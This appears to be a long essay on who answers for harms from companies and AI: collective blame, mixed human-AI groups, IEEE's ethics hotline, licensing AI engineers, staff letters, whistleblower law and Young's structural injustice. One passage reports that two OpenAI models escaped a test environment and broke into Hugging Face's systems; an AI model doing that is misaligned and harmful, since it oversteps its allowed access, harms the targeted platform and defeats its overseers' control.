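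Miller thinks a company's lack of feeling is a serious defect. Guilt and other people's anger push a wrongdoer to make amends, but a company cannot feel this pressure apart from its members. Someone has to propose a vote to change the rules, and if the blame belongs to "the company", everyone may wait for someone else to do it. Velasquez does not face this problem because he thinks there is no separate agent that could feel guilty.

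Other critics doubt that blaming companies serves a purpose. *The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit* accepts Pettit's claim that companies can bear moral responsibility but argues that we shouldn't assign it to them, because doing so achieves nothing worthwhile that we couldn't achieve otherwise and conflicts with the basic values of a liberal society. Rönnegard (2024), in *Corporate Accountability. Not Moral Responsibility*, calls corporate moral agency a fallacy and wants business ethics to rely more on political philosophy and the rule of law. On either view, courts can still impose fines or damages on companies.

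These critics underrate what an organization's admission of fault can do for victims. Storrs-Fox's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* discusses Britain's infected blood scandal, in which the National Health Service (NHS) gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products despite a known risk. After the inquiry's final report in May 2024, the prime minister and the head of NHS England apologized on behalf of the state and the NHS. Much of the wrongdoing was decades old, so apologies for their own conduct would not have covered most of it. The victims had a complaint against the institutions, and many of the people who had run them were gone.

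### How blame reaches the staff

Many collectivists hold that a company's blame passes down to all or nearly all of its members. Miller tests this with a variation on the ignition switch case. An engineer who thinks the switch is unsafe votes against it, pleads with her colleagues, complains repeatedly to her superiors, writes to board members (whose mail is screened) and publishes a blog post. The company demotes her for "disruptive behavior". If blame came with membership, both she and a mailroom worker who had never heard of the switch would deserve some. A collectivist could say that inherited blame is very light and doesn't justify resentment. Miller replies that blame this light wouldn't make anyone fix the company either.

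Someone might still blame the engineer for working there at all. Miller compares this to keeping a pet tiger, where the owner is at fault however careful he is, because tigers endanger people for no good purpose. She thinks making cars is different, unless the carmaker has a dubious record. Jacob Coxon's accusation against Anthropic and OpenAI was, in effect, that racing to build superintelligence is more like keeping a tiger than making cars. If he was right, their ordinary employees have much more to answer for.

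Blame could instead depend on what each member contributed. List shows that two obvious tests fail. If only those whose votes made the difference are to blame, nobody is to blame after a unanimous vote under majority rule, such as the five executives' vote to release a model. If only those who voted for the outcome are to blame, none of the judges in the court is, because they all disagreed with its verdict. A subtler test, similar to Thompson's, counts an act as a contribution if it was a necessary part of some set of acts that was enough for the result. All five executives pass this test. But Ben also passes it for the launch, since his yes on the sensing, together with the other yes votes, was enough to ship. He contributed only an honest answer to a question about sensors, and nobody should blame him for that.

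List assigns blame by role to people who carry out a company's decisions (such as managers), people who authorize them (such as directors, shareholders and even regulators), and people who design the organization. They are responsible only to the extent that they played these roles knowingly and voluntarily, and their shares of responsibility need not add up to the company's. Miller bases blame on authority combined with knowledge. The two tests give the same result for a chief executive but can give different results for a small shareholder, who helps to authorize what the company does but has almost no say in it. Authority is the better guide to how much blame someone deserves, because it is closer to the control that blame requires.

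The carmaker with the outdated approval process might have no current employee who is to blame. Its new managers would still have to repair the process and help the people it injured. Miller accepts that board members who arrive after the harm have duties of this kind, because the company is best placed to put things right and can act only through them. If they refused, they would be to blame for refusing, even though they had no part in the original wrong.

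### When some of the members are machines

Companies increasingly give AI agents work that employees used to do. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a company can be seen as a kind of artificial intelligence, a goal-directed agent that people have built out of people and rules. He proposes that regulators permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can make and follow moral judgements, or if someone has agreed in advance to take on the liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous, and that an agreement to take on liability can plausibly fill a gap in responsibility only if there is an independent reason to hold the group responsible. A carmaker that promises to answer for its cars can plausibly be held responsible because it designs and tests them, but a shell company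 with no engineers would not become blameworthy by making the same promise.

Several AI agents may also come to act as one without anyone intending it. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, count a group as a collective agent if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed predicts what it does. They illustrate this with a common design for learning systems, in which an "actor" is trained to choose actions that a "critic" scores highly, and the critic is trained to predict the real reward. Neither part aims at the reward, but together they behave as if they did. Anything counts as an agent in a trivial sense, they admit, because we can always say that it wants nothing in particular, so they also define a non-trivial kind whose behaviour changes with its circumstances. Even a thermostat has this kind of agency, so a team of AI agents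 could have it and still be unable to tell right from wrong.

Storrs-Fox considers when a group of people and AI agents is to blame for what it does. We don't hold a dog morally guilty for dirtying a carpet, because dogs can't understand moral matters, and he cites many recent writers who think current AI systems can't either. A company can understand moral matters through its human members, and it keeps this ability when it adds machines. But he argues that a group is to blame for a particular action only if it could apply its moral understanding to *that* action, which requires people in the right positions.

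Suppose AI systems replace Ben and Chloe in the launch vote and cast the same votes, and the feature ships automatically once both parts pass. Ana still votes, but she sees only her own ballot. No human considers whether to ship a feature that two of the three reviewers would have held back, so on Storrs-Fox's account the company may not be to blame for shipping it. If a release manager saw all the votes and could stop the launch, the company could be to blame, and in many cases the manager would be too. Storrs-Fox would still want to hold the whole group responsible, because each person's share may be very small.

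Storrs-Fox doubts that we could always avoid the problem by blaming the company's human members as a separate group, because such a group might not exist. A university's left-handed employees have no goals or decisions as a group, and they would not acquire any if AI agents replaced all their right-handed colleagues. He therefore thinks there will often be reason to require AI agents to act, as far as possible, only as members of mixed groups, so that a group can answer for any harm an agent does.

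On his account, a company can still be to blame if it takes people out of the decisions most likely to go wrong, even though doing so seems to offer a way to escape blame. Somebody has to decide to take them out, and the company's human members can apply their moral understanding to that decision. Miller's caretakers have to answer for it in any case. If the carmaker's directors removed the release manager because she kept stopping launches, the company would be to blame for removing her and for the accidents it could have expected to follow.

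## What engineers owe as a profession

If a carmaker's directors remove a release manager because she keeps stopping launches, her successor will be under pressure to stop fewer. The engineering profession could relieve that pressure by setting the kind of common standard Davis recommends and telling release managers at every carmaker to refuse to sign until the software has passed the same tests. But when a duty belongs to engineers in general, no particular engineer has a task to carry out, so the profession has to turn the duty into tasks for particular people.

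A code of ethics sets out some of what engineers owe as a profession. Since 1990 the code of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has required members to disclose promptly anything that might endanger the public. IEEE also commits them to support colleagues who follow the code and not to retaliate against anyone who reports a violation. If everyone at the carmaker belonged to IEEE, the code would require the test engineer to report that the software misses people with bulky loads, her colleagues to support her, and her manager not to punish her. But the code does not bind a manager who never joined, and people can write braking software without joining IEEE.

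Most engineers work for organizations rather than in independent practice, and Fielder (1981) argued in *Collective Responsibility in Engineering* that this greatly limits their ability to exercise collective responsibility. He considered collective responsibility an important feature of a profession, so he seriously questioned whether engineering is one.

Many doctors work for hospitals and medicine is still a profession, so employment alone can't explain the difficulty. One difference is that when a doctor refuses an order, the hospital can't replace them with someone who has no license. Another is that employers have influence inside engineering societies. Herkert cites the historian Edwin Layton's observation that many of the societies' leaders are engineers who moved into management, and adds that companies often pay for employees to take part.

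### The IEEE ethics hotline

IEEE began supporting individual engineers after a case in the early 1970s. Three engineers working on the Bay Area Rapid Transit system, a railway around San Francisco, found unsafe practices and went to the board when their managers ignored their concerns. Their employer fired them. In 1975 IEEE filed a brief in their lawsuit, arguing that an engineer's contract includes an implied promise to protect the public, so firing an engineer for keeping that promise breaks the contract. The parties settled, so the argument did not become a precedent.

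In 1978 IEEE set up a committee to discipline members who broke its code of ethics and to support members whose employers punished them for following it. The committee soon backed an engineer in a dispute over New York City's emergency call system, and then did almost nothing for 18 years. Stephen Unger, who chaired IEEE's ethics committee in 1997 and 1998, gives this account in *The Assault on IEEE Ethics Support* (1999). He thinks the committee was inactive probably because hardly anyone knew that it offered support.

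In August 1996 IEEE opened an ethics hotline. One caller had discovered that a misplaced valve in his company's respirator could expose infants to dangerously high lung pressure. Another said his managers had told him to falsify test results to cheat a supplier of computer chips. A hospital programmer reported that his group was behind schedule on software for monitoring intensive-care patients and planned to catch up by testing less. The volunteers who answered gave no legal advice and never told callers what to do, though they sometimes warned that a case would be hard to prove and that the caller might do better to find another job. Two callers later won IEEE's formal support.

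IEEE's executive committee closed the hotline in August 1997, after its insurance committee called it too risky. Unger had asked other organizations about the risk of lawsuits. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which had about as many members as IEEE, answered more than 7,000 ethics calls a year, and none had led to a lawsuit. Insurers offered IEEE a million dollars of cover for about $5,000 a year, or $50 to $100 a call, since the hotline handled one or two calls a week. A task force appointed by the executive committee recommended reopening the hotline, but the committee rejected the advice in February 1998 and refused to release the report.

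Unger answered many of the calls himself, so he is not a neutral witness, and one uneventful year is little evidence about the risk of a rare lawsuit. The accountants' record is much better evidence, and Unger says nobody explained to him why the insurance would not be enough. Another motive, according to Herkert, was that some people in IEEE did not want it to mediate between members and their employers. In 1998 IEEE changed its by-laws to forbid the ethics committee from advising individuals. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Key Milestones Missing From an Ethics Support Timeline on The Institute*, which Unger and other concerned members wrote in 2017, IEEE also adopted a rule in 2005 that kept the committee out of ethical disputes between employees and employers. Both restrictions were still in force when they wrote.

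IEEE's ethics committee now mainly advises the board, recommends educational programs and handles discipline. IEEE's *Committee Vision and Mission* still lists requests for support among the matters the committee may consider, and the ban on advice seems to have narrowed to advice about complaints. IEEE also has a confidential reporting line, but it set this up for concerns about people acting on IEEE's behalf, not for engineers asking what to do about an employer's faulty respirator.

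The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main society for computer scientists, goes further on paper. Under its 2018 code, members must report signs of risk in a system and may have to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing. ACM can discipline members who violate the code, but expulsion does not stop anyone from working as a programmer.

Engineering societies have been bolder about public policy. In 2002 several American societies jointly declared that engineers must deliver solutions that are "environmentally and socially sustainable". Herkert suggests that societies take joint positions more easily because together they can offset the influence of companies, and because such statements improve the profession's image. A position on sustainability also doesn't accuse any member's employer of wrongdoing, which is probably why it is easier to publish than advice to an engineer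 dealing with a dangerous valve.

### Licensing AI engineers

A licensing requirement would bind engineers who don't adopt a voluntary code. People have debated licensing software engineers for decades, as Schneier (2024) notes in *Licensing AI Engineers*. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, the law professor Chinmayi Sharma (2025) argues that a federal board should license everyone who builds commercial AI products. Applicants would have to complete standardized training, including courses in safety, security and ethics that few AI degrees require, and demonstrate their competence. They would then have to follow detailed technical and ethical standards, and the board could fine them, restrict their work or take away their licenses.

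Sharma thinks a license would give engineers power against their employers. A hospital can't order a doctor to see twice as many patients if that would force her to commit malpractice. Similarly, if professional standards prohibited publishing highly capable models for anyone to download, Meta could not make its engineers do it. Employers would probably pay for malpractice insurance, as hospitals do, which would give them their own reason to avoid such orders. The carmaker's release manager could tell her director that signing without a joint test would put her license at risk, and any replacement's too. The director could still fire her, but would gain much less by doing so.

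Sharma also wants whoever gives final approval to an AI product to answer for all the work on it, from choosing the data to testing the model. She takes this from the Hyatt Regency walkway collapse, which killed 114 people in 1981. An engineer on that project argued that each engineer was responsible only for his own part of the design. The conduct committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers rejected this and held that the engineer who seals the final design is responsible for every part of it. Under such a rule, someone at the carmaker would have had a duty to check how the two programs worked together. The rule is fair only if the person who signs has the time to check the work and the authority to delay the release, because otherwise the company could blame that person for faults they had no chance to find or fix.

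One objection is that nobody yet knows what the standards should say. Another law professor, Bryan Choi, doubts that AI engineering is mature enough for a professional standard of care. Sharma replies that this immaturity is a reason to license AI engineers, because they would then have to work the standards out. Her model is psychiatry's diagnostic manual, which took thousands of experts six years. That is far too slow for a field in which companies release new models every few months, so the board would have to settle for rougher rules and revise them often.

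Sharma wants courts to judge licensed engineers by what is customary in their field, which would protect a careful engineer from a jury that doesn't understand her work. But careless practices can be customary. If every company tests its models for two weeks when the models need two months, an engineer who stops after two weeks still meets that standard. The board's standards would help the public only if they were stricter than the industry's habits.

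The industry might also capture the board. Sharma admits that professions have lowered their own standards, failed to enforce them and kept competitors out. She quotes a complaint that professional discipline is "too slow, too secret, too soft, and too self-regulated". She suggests filling at least half the board with people who do not practice AI engineering, and letting a separate agency enforce the standards, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for accounting. These measures should help stop engineers from protecting one another. They would do less about a handful of companies employing many of the people who understand the most advanced models, including those the board would need to consult.

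Companies could also move the work to countries that require no license. Legislators could limit this by requiring a licensed engineer to approve any AI product sold in the United States, wherever it was built, much as imported cars must meet domestic safety rules. But that would not cover models that a company uses only internally, and Sharma's proposal has a similar gap because it exempts research. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that OpenAI described one of them as a research prototype it never meant to release. The engineers who built that model might not have needed a license. It would be better to base the requirement on what a model can do, whether or not anyone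 plans to sell it.

### Joint letters by AI staff

AI engineers can also act together without a professional society or a license. On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of several competing AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and Willison (2026) later counted 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

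The signatories were especially worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down. Experts told Nolan that no company can credibly do so alone, because it would fall behind less cautious rivals. This is the same kind of prisoner's dilemma that Gogoll and Müller expect among car owners who choose their own ethics settings.

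TheZvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that OpenAI, responding as a company, said the world might at some point need to pace AI and that it hoped to contribute to government-led work. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause its own model training. A company can therefore stop by itself, at least briefly, when it is alarmed enough. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would let the government block risky training and would impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

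Whether signing a joint letter fulfills an engineer's duty depends on which duty we mean. AI staff who think the race is dangerous resemble Virginia Held's bystanders, and a letter is a reasonable way to start organizing. But a bystander who shouts that somebody should organize the crowd and then goes back to watching has not done enough. If the government ignores the letter, the signatories have to try something else.

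Signing also doesn't change anyone's duties at work. A tester who signs still has to report a failed test. A chief executive who signs can do far more than a junior engineer. He can decide how closely his company monitors its own models without waiting for a government or a rival, so his signature is at most a small part of what he owes.

The signatories probably risked little by signing the letter, since their bosses had signed it too. Another letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asked more of employers. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen restrictions on its use of AI. Signing at personal risk is better evidence of conviction, but low-risk signatures can do more good if they persuade a government to act.

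### Whistleblower protection

In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million of equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for a right to warn the public. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they protect people who report violations of the law, and the risks these employees feared were not illegal.

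California has partly fixed this. Since January 2026, section 1107.1 of its Labor Code (reproduced by FindLaw) has prohibited developers of the most powerful models from retaliating against certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but the company need not have broken any law. She may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, her superiors or a colleague with authority to investigate. She doesn't have to raise the concern inside the company first, whereas De George wanted engineers to do so before going public.

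If a dismissed employee sues and shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, tell the employee each month what they are doing about her report, and inform their directors every quarter.

The protection is narrow. A catastrophic risk must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, and the model must contribute in one of a few listed ways, such as helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The new section protects reports of such a danger only from employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower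 Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected violations, including those of the state's new AI safety act.

| Who reports what | To whom | Protection in California |
|---|---|---|
| A safety tester reports that a model could help someone kill thousands with a virus | Attorney general | Yes, with reasonable cause |
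| A web designer at the same company reports the same danger | Attorney general | Only if she reasonably suspects a violation of the law |
| The designer reports that her company, a large developer, misled the public about catastrophic risks | Attorney general | Yes, under the general law |
| An outside contractor who tests the model reports the danger | Attorney general | Probably none |
| The safety tester tells a newspaper about the danger | The press | None under the new section |

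The contractor's position is especially weak, and AI companies often use contractors to test models for dangers, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. LawAI also finds the state's maximum fine for retaliation, $10,000, too small to deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue. A lawsuit by the employee would be a greater threat. The act covers only developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026 LawAI knew of only two, OpenAI and xAI, though others may have crossed the threshold since.

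The law weakens the excuse that speaking up is too dangerous, so the staff it covers have more of a duty to speak up. But a tester still has to judge whether a flaw could hurt more than 50 people in one incident, and she might lose her protection if a court finds her belief unreasonable. The attorney general's hotline refers reports to the authorities and isn't meant to help her decide. A professional society could provide an experienced engineer from outside the company to help her, as IEEE did until 1997.

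No federal law gives AI staff similar protection. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, an employee who suffered retaliation for reporting a dangerous flaw could get her job back with double her lost pay under the bill. LegisLetter still listed the bill as in committee in June 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

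## What users, citizens and governments answer for

If Congress lets the whistleblower bill lapse, part of the responsibility will lie outside the AI industry. Legislators will have failed to pass it, most voters will never have asked them to, and customers will have kept paying for the models. Few of these people will have done anything we would normally call wrong. In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2005) used the example of clothes made in sweatshops to ask what people in this position owe.

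The American department store J.C. Penney bought from more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries, so its shoppers had no contact with the women who sewed their shirts. A factory owner who cheats those women is to blame, but he can often truthfully say that rivals would undercut him if he paid more. Young expects that if one factory closes, two more will open elsewhere. She calls this structural injustice, in which people who mostly follow accepted rules together put a large group at risk of domination or deprivation while others benefit.

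Young calls the usual way of assigning blame the liability model. It requires a causal link between the harm and an act that someone did voluntarily and with adequate knowledge. She keeps this model for the factory owner and adds a "social connection model" for everyone who contributes to the unjust process. They share a forward-looking responsibility to change the process, but they are not to blame just for taking part. Punishing the owner does not release shoppers from this responsibility. Nor does shopping elsewhere, because a lone boycott has no effect and, as Young argued in 2004, almost nobody can withdraw from every unjust process. Shoppers have to act with others, for example by organizing a larger boycott or pressing a government to enforce its labor laws.

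### Who owes more

Himmelreich's crosswalk example is an AI case of this kind. Damages law gives carmakers a reason to take more care in rich neighborhoods. Suppose a carmaker trains its software to minimize total costs, and the cars learn to slow down less in poor neighborhoods. Nobody intended to endanger poorer pedestrians. The courts applied the law, the engineers used a standard method, and the owners wanted short trips.

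Young thought that people in such a process have different responsibilities. According to the Carnegie Council's summary of her talk, these depend on four things: power to influence the process, privilege gained from it, an interest in changing it, and collective ability, meaning access to groups that can organize people. The table applies them to four people connected with the cars.

| | Power | Privilege | Interest | Collective ability |
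|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car owner | Little alone | Shorter trips | Little, unless she also walks there | Other owners |
| Voter in a poor neighborhood | One vote | None | Great, since she crosses those streets | A residents' association |
| Regulator | Can order the carmaker to change the software | Little | Little personally | Can summon every carmaker |
| Engineer | Can find the pattern in the data | Salary and perhaps shares | Little | Colleagues and an engineering society |

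The regulator owes the most, because she can order a change that the others can only ask for. The engineer should report the pattern, which outsiders would struggle to find. The voter has the strongest interest and little power. Young still gives victims a share of the responsibility, because they know the problem best and gain the most from organizing. She says they usually succeed only with support from others, so the car owner should probably back the residents' campaign.

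These grounds help people decide where to put their effort, but not how much effort is enough. Young admits nobody can work against every injustice they take part in, and she leaves people a lot of discretion. That is reasonable for the car owner but too lenient for the regulator, whose job is to make the streets safe. Young is stricter with governments. She sees no excuse for American authorities that fail to enforce labor standards, though she accepts that some poorer countries are severely constrained.

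*Responsibility for Justice* (Risse 2011), a review of Young's last book, compares her view with John Rawls's division of responsibility. For Rawls, citizens must collectively maintain fair background conditions and individually adjust their aims to what they can fairly expect. Risse points out that the same people have both responsibilities. The car owner may enjoy a quick trip within the rules, but as a citizen she also has to help make the rules fair. In *Individuals as Agents of Justice*, McKeown develops Young's view to argue that individuals, and not only states, are responsible for justice and should take part in global civil society.

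### Whether anyone is left at fault

Suppose the regulator learns about the crosswalks and does nothing for two years. In a foreword to Young's book, Martha Nussbaum objects that someone who had a responsibility and let the time for it pass is guilty of not having taken it up (quoted in Smyth, 2021, *Structural Injustice and the Emotions*). Young seems to deny this, because her forward-looking responsibility is always about what to do next.

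Barry and Ferracioli (2013), in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, add that the model gives people a reason to delay making sacrifices, since nobody will hold the failure against them in twenty years. They also think the model is unfair, because a government that wasted its money could plead that it can no longer afford reforms and leave more of the cost to governments that were careful.

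Barry and Ferracioli also doubt that structural injustice has as few culprits as Young suggests. One of her main examples is Sandy, a single mother who faces homelessness although no landlord or official has obviously wronged her. They reply that political leaders decided how much to spend on social housing, and that we can hold those leaders responsible for deciding badly. Legislators who kept the damages rule knowing what it did to poorer pedestrians could be held responsible in a similar way.

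Smyth criticizes Young on other grounds but denies that she contradicts herself. "Tomorrow is Sunday" is true on Saturday and false on Sunday, and a responsibility could likewise exist before the time for action passes and not afterward. Guljar (2026) defends Young in *Reimagining Justice Beyond Blame*, arguing that her critics expect the social connection model to serve the liability model's purpose, when a just society needs both. He adds that organized groups can put public pressure on powerful people whether or not those people feel guilty.

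Young also accepted that people "can and should be criticized for not taking action", as Smyth quotes her, but she didn't want others to blame them. Smyth thinks this distinction fails in practice because criticism and blame feel the same to the person receiving them.

Guljar gives the most useful reply, but he concedes much of Nussbaum's point. If both models apply, we can use the liability model to judge how people responded to the responsibility they had under the social connection model. The regulator had the knowledge, the power and the duty to act, so she is to blame for the two years of delay. The car owner is not to blame for buying the car, and because she could choose among many causes and many ways to help, it would be hard to show that she failed in any particular duty. People with little power will therefore seldom be at fault, but this does not excuse people with a lot of power.

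### Sharing the cost of crashes

Young asks users to help change an unjust process, but users might also owe money for harm that nobody could have prevented. In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) consider cars that drive themselves at least as safely as an average person. They think blaming a user for a death she had no real chance to prevent would defame her. But she chose to use a car knowing that it might hurt someone, and every other user took much the same risk, so if her car kills a pedestrian and her neighbor's does not, she was "simply unlucky". They conclude that users should pay for the damage collectively, through a tax or compulsory insurance that might depend partly on distance driven.

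The philosopher Thomas Nagel held that luck can matter morally. A driver who speeds and kills a child has much more to reproach himself for than one who speeds and gets home safely, but a driver who was not at fault has nothing to reproach himself for. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that no driver is entirely without fault, because even careful driving puts others at some risk. If Nagel were right, luck would greatly affect how much blame a driver deserves for even the smallest fault. Nagel could answer that ordinary careful driving isn't a fault, but that would not justify singling out the unlucky user of a self-driving car, who was no more careless than anyone else.

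Compulsory insurance would spread the cost of crashes across all users. Suppose, for illustration, that ten million self-driving cars each travel 15,000 kilometers a year and injure someone once every two million kilometers, at an average cost of $100,000. That makes 75,000 crashes and a total bill of $7.5 billion a year. If each user paid for her own car's crashes, about one in 133 would owe an average of $100,000 each year and the rest would owe nothing. With insurance, each user would pay $750 a year, and victims' compensation would not depend on what the user could afford.

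Taxing only the users of self-driving cars would be a mistake, because it would penalize people for choosing the safer car. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin cite German statistics from 2005 to 2009 in which ordinary cars had about one injury accident every 1.46 million kilometers. At the same cost per crash, an ordinary driver's share would be about $1,030.

Insurance also does little to make cars safer if every model costs the same to insure. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would limit manufacturers' liability enough that companies keep developing life-saving cars, but still hold a company liable if it knowingly sold a car with a major defect, as they say Ford did with the Pinto. Insurers could also charge more for models that crash more often, which would give buyers a reason to avoid them. Even then, a user who has paid her premium has covered only her share of the damage, and Young would still want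 her to do something about the crosswalks.

### Blaming people for using AI

Public arguments about AI users are often about whether a person should use AI at all. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, call this a moral framing and contrast it with a political framing, which is about what companies and governments should have to do. For example, after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that polite messages to chatbots waste computing power, some people called on users to be less polite, and researchers calculated how much energy a thank-you uses. A political response would require companies to measure and disclose the energy their data centers use.

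Maitra and colleagues think disclaimers also shift responsibility to users. ChatGPT's notice, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info", leaves the checking to them. The researchers cite a study in which AI assistants misrepresented news content 45 percent of the time, and argue that the confident tone of the answers makes people less likely to check. Character.AI reminded users that its companions were not real people, and Replika, another companion app, warned that its AI was not equipped to give advice. Maitra and colleagues question why teenagers can freely use an app that is misleading enough to need such a warning.

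A disclaimer is fair when users can act on it and the company can't easily do the work for them. If lawyers ask a research tool 100,000 questions a day and spend five minutes checking that the cases in each answer exist, they spend more than 8,300 hours a day on a task the company could largely automate. Maitra and colleagues agree that courts have rightly penalized some lawyers who cited invented cases. Lawyers still have a professional duty to check what they file, but that duty doesn't remove the company's. A warning does even less for a lonely teenager, who may know perfectly well that her AI companion isn't real and still depend on it.

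Maitra and colleagues also claim that moral blame on users crowds out political action, because public attention is limited. They say that empirical studies of climate discourse "establish" this, but they give no sample sizes or measured effects, and a finding about climate messages might not hold for AI. They also cite Matej Cíbik, who thinks the campaign against slavery achieved more by calling for abolition than by calling for the freeing of slaves. He thinks this directed attention to the law instead of to individual owners, but one historical example can't show how often crowding out happens.

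The campaign against sweatshops is some evidence on the other side. Activists handed leaflets to shoppers outside stores such as Gap and Nike and asked them to take responsibility for how the clothes were made. The movement still turned to politics. Young reports that in April 2003 Milwaukee's Common Council voted unanimously to buy city staff's clothing only from manufacturers that met certain labor standards. Barry and Ferracioli argue that blaming Nike made it easier to mobilize ordinary citizens, who were wearing its shoes. In *A Tech Blame Game*, Ware (2018) reports the worry that blaming groups makes individuals feel their own choices hardly matter, which is the opposite of Maitra and colleagues' worry.

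What a message asks people to do may matter more than whether it makes a moral appeal. Someone told only to send fewer prompts may feel she has done her part once she does. The leaflets, by contrast, gave shoppers a cause they could join. Researchers could test this by showing one group a message about their own AI use, a second group the same message with a request to support a law on data centers, and a third group no message, then measuring support for the law. Until there is evidence of this kind about AI, the risk of crowding out is plausible but not established.

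In Young's model, users have a personal responsibility that they can meet only through collective action, so there is no need to choose between the two framings. Young also thought blame was often a poor way to start, because people who feel accused look for excuses or for someone else to accuse. Maitra and colleagues object to companies and governments using users' responsibility as a reason to do less, but they do not deny that users have some.

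### What public consent would require

Widespread use of a product is weak evidence that the public has consented to it, though a company might argue that millions of people chose it. Many users do not know the risks, and some can't refuse. An accountant whose employer requires her to use an AI assistant may use it only to keep her job. Other people bear the risks without using the product at all, such as a pedestrian in front of a self-driving car.

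Even free and well-informed use would not show that people want the system as a whole. In the prisoner's dilemma over ethics settings, each person has a reason to buy a selfish car, though all of them would be safer if nobody did. A million people could buy selfish cars and still vote in a referendum to ban them.

A technology can also benefit people who never agreed to it. The philosopher Patrick Lin, whom Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin quote, imagines self-driving cars that save 20,000 people a year but are implicated in 4,000 new deaths. He is troubled that some of those killed would otherwise have lived. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin answer that if the cars lower everyone's risk, as judged before anyone knows who will die, they are in everyone's interest, including that of the people who later die. This is a good reason for a government to allow the cars, but it doesn't mean that people have consented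 to them, just as an operation can be good for a patient who hasn't consented to it.

No large public will agree unanimously, so the realistic standard is a fair collective decision. People would need to know the main risks and who bears them. Those affected, including people who don't use the technology, would need a say, with the power to reject it, before refusing became too difficult. The Danish lay groups that questioned experts and reported to parliament came closer to meeting this standard than sales figures do. A general election is weaker evidence of such a decision, because a single vote covers hundreds of issues.

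A majority also can't consent on behalf of a minority that it puts in greater danger. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin admit that their defense of self-driving cars would face a serious problem if the cars raised the risk for an identifiable group. If the cars made poor neighborhoods more dangerous than human drivers had, a vote by the rest of the city would not be enough to justify them. The government would have to find out whether this was happening, so it should approve the cars for a limited period, collect the data from every crosswalk and publish it before anyone votes on renewing the approval.

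## How blame is placed at the wrong level

People could blame the wrong party for a self-driving car crash even if the city had data from every crosswalk showing where the cars are dangerous. They might blame the passenger who failed to grab the wheel, competition between carmakers that no single company can stop, or the car itself. Any of these may have contributed to the crash, but blaming them is a mistake when it hides the responsibility of someone who knew more about the danger and had more control over it.

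### The person nearest the accident

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside. One of her examples in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Many people blamed the operators, but a light on the control panel had misled them. It showed that the system had sent a command to close a valve, and they took it to mean that the valve had closed.

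The best-known case involving a self-driving car is the death of Elaine Herzberg. An Uber test car hit her in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018, as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated, reported in 2019 that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software labeled her a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object at different moments, but never a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-installed emergency braking whenever its own software was driving.

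The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. The Board concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid or soften the crash if she had been watching the road, and it named her distraction as the probable cause. It listed several failings at Uber as contributing factors and traced them to a poor safety culture. A few months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It could check recordings of its drivers but rarely did, and had done too little about "automation complacency", people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works.

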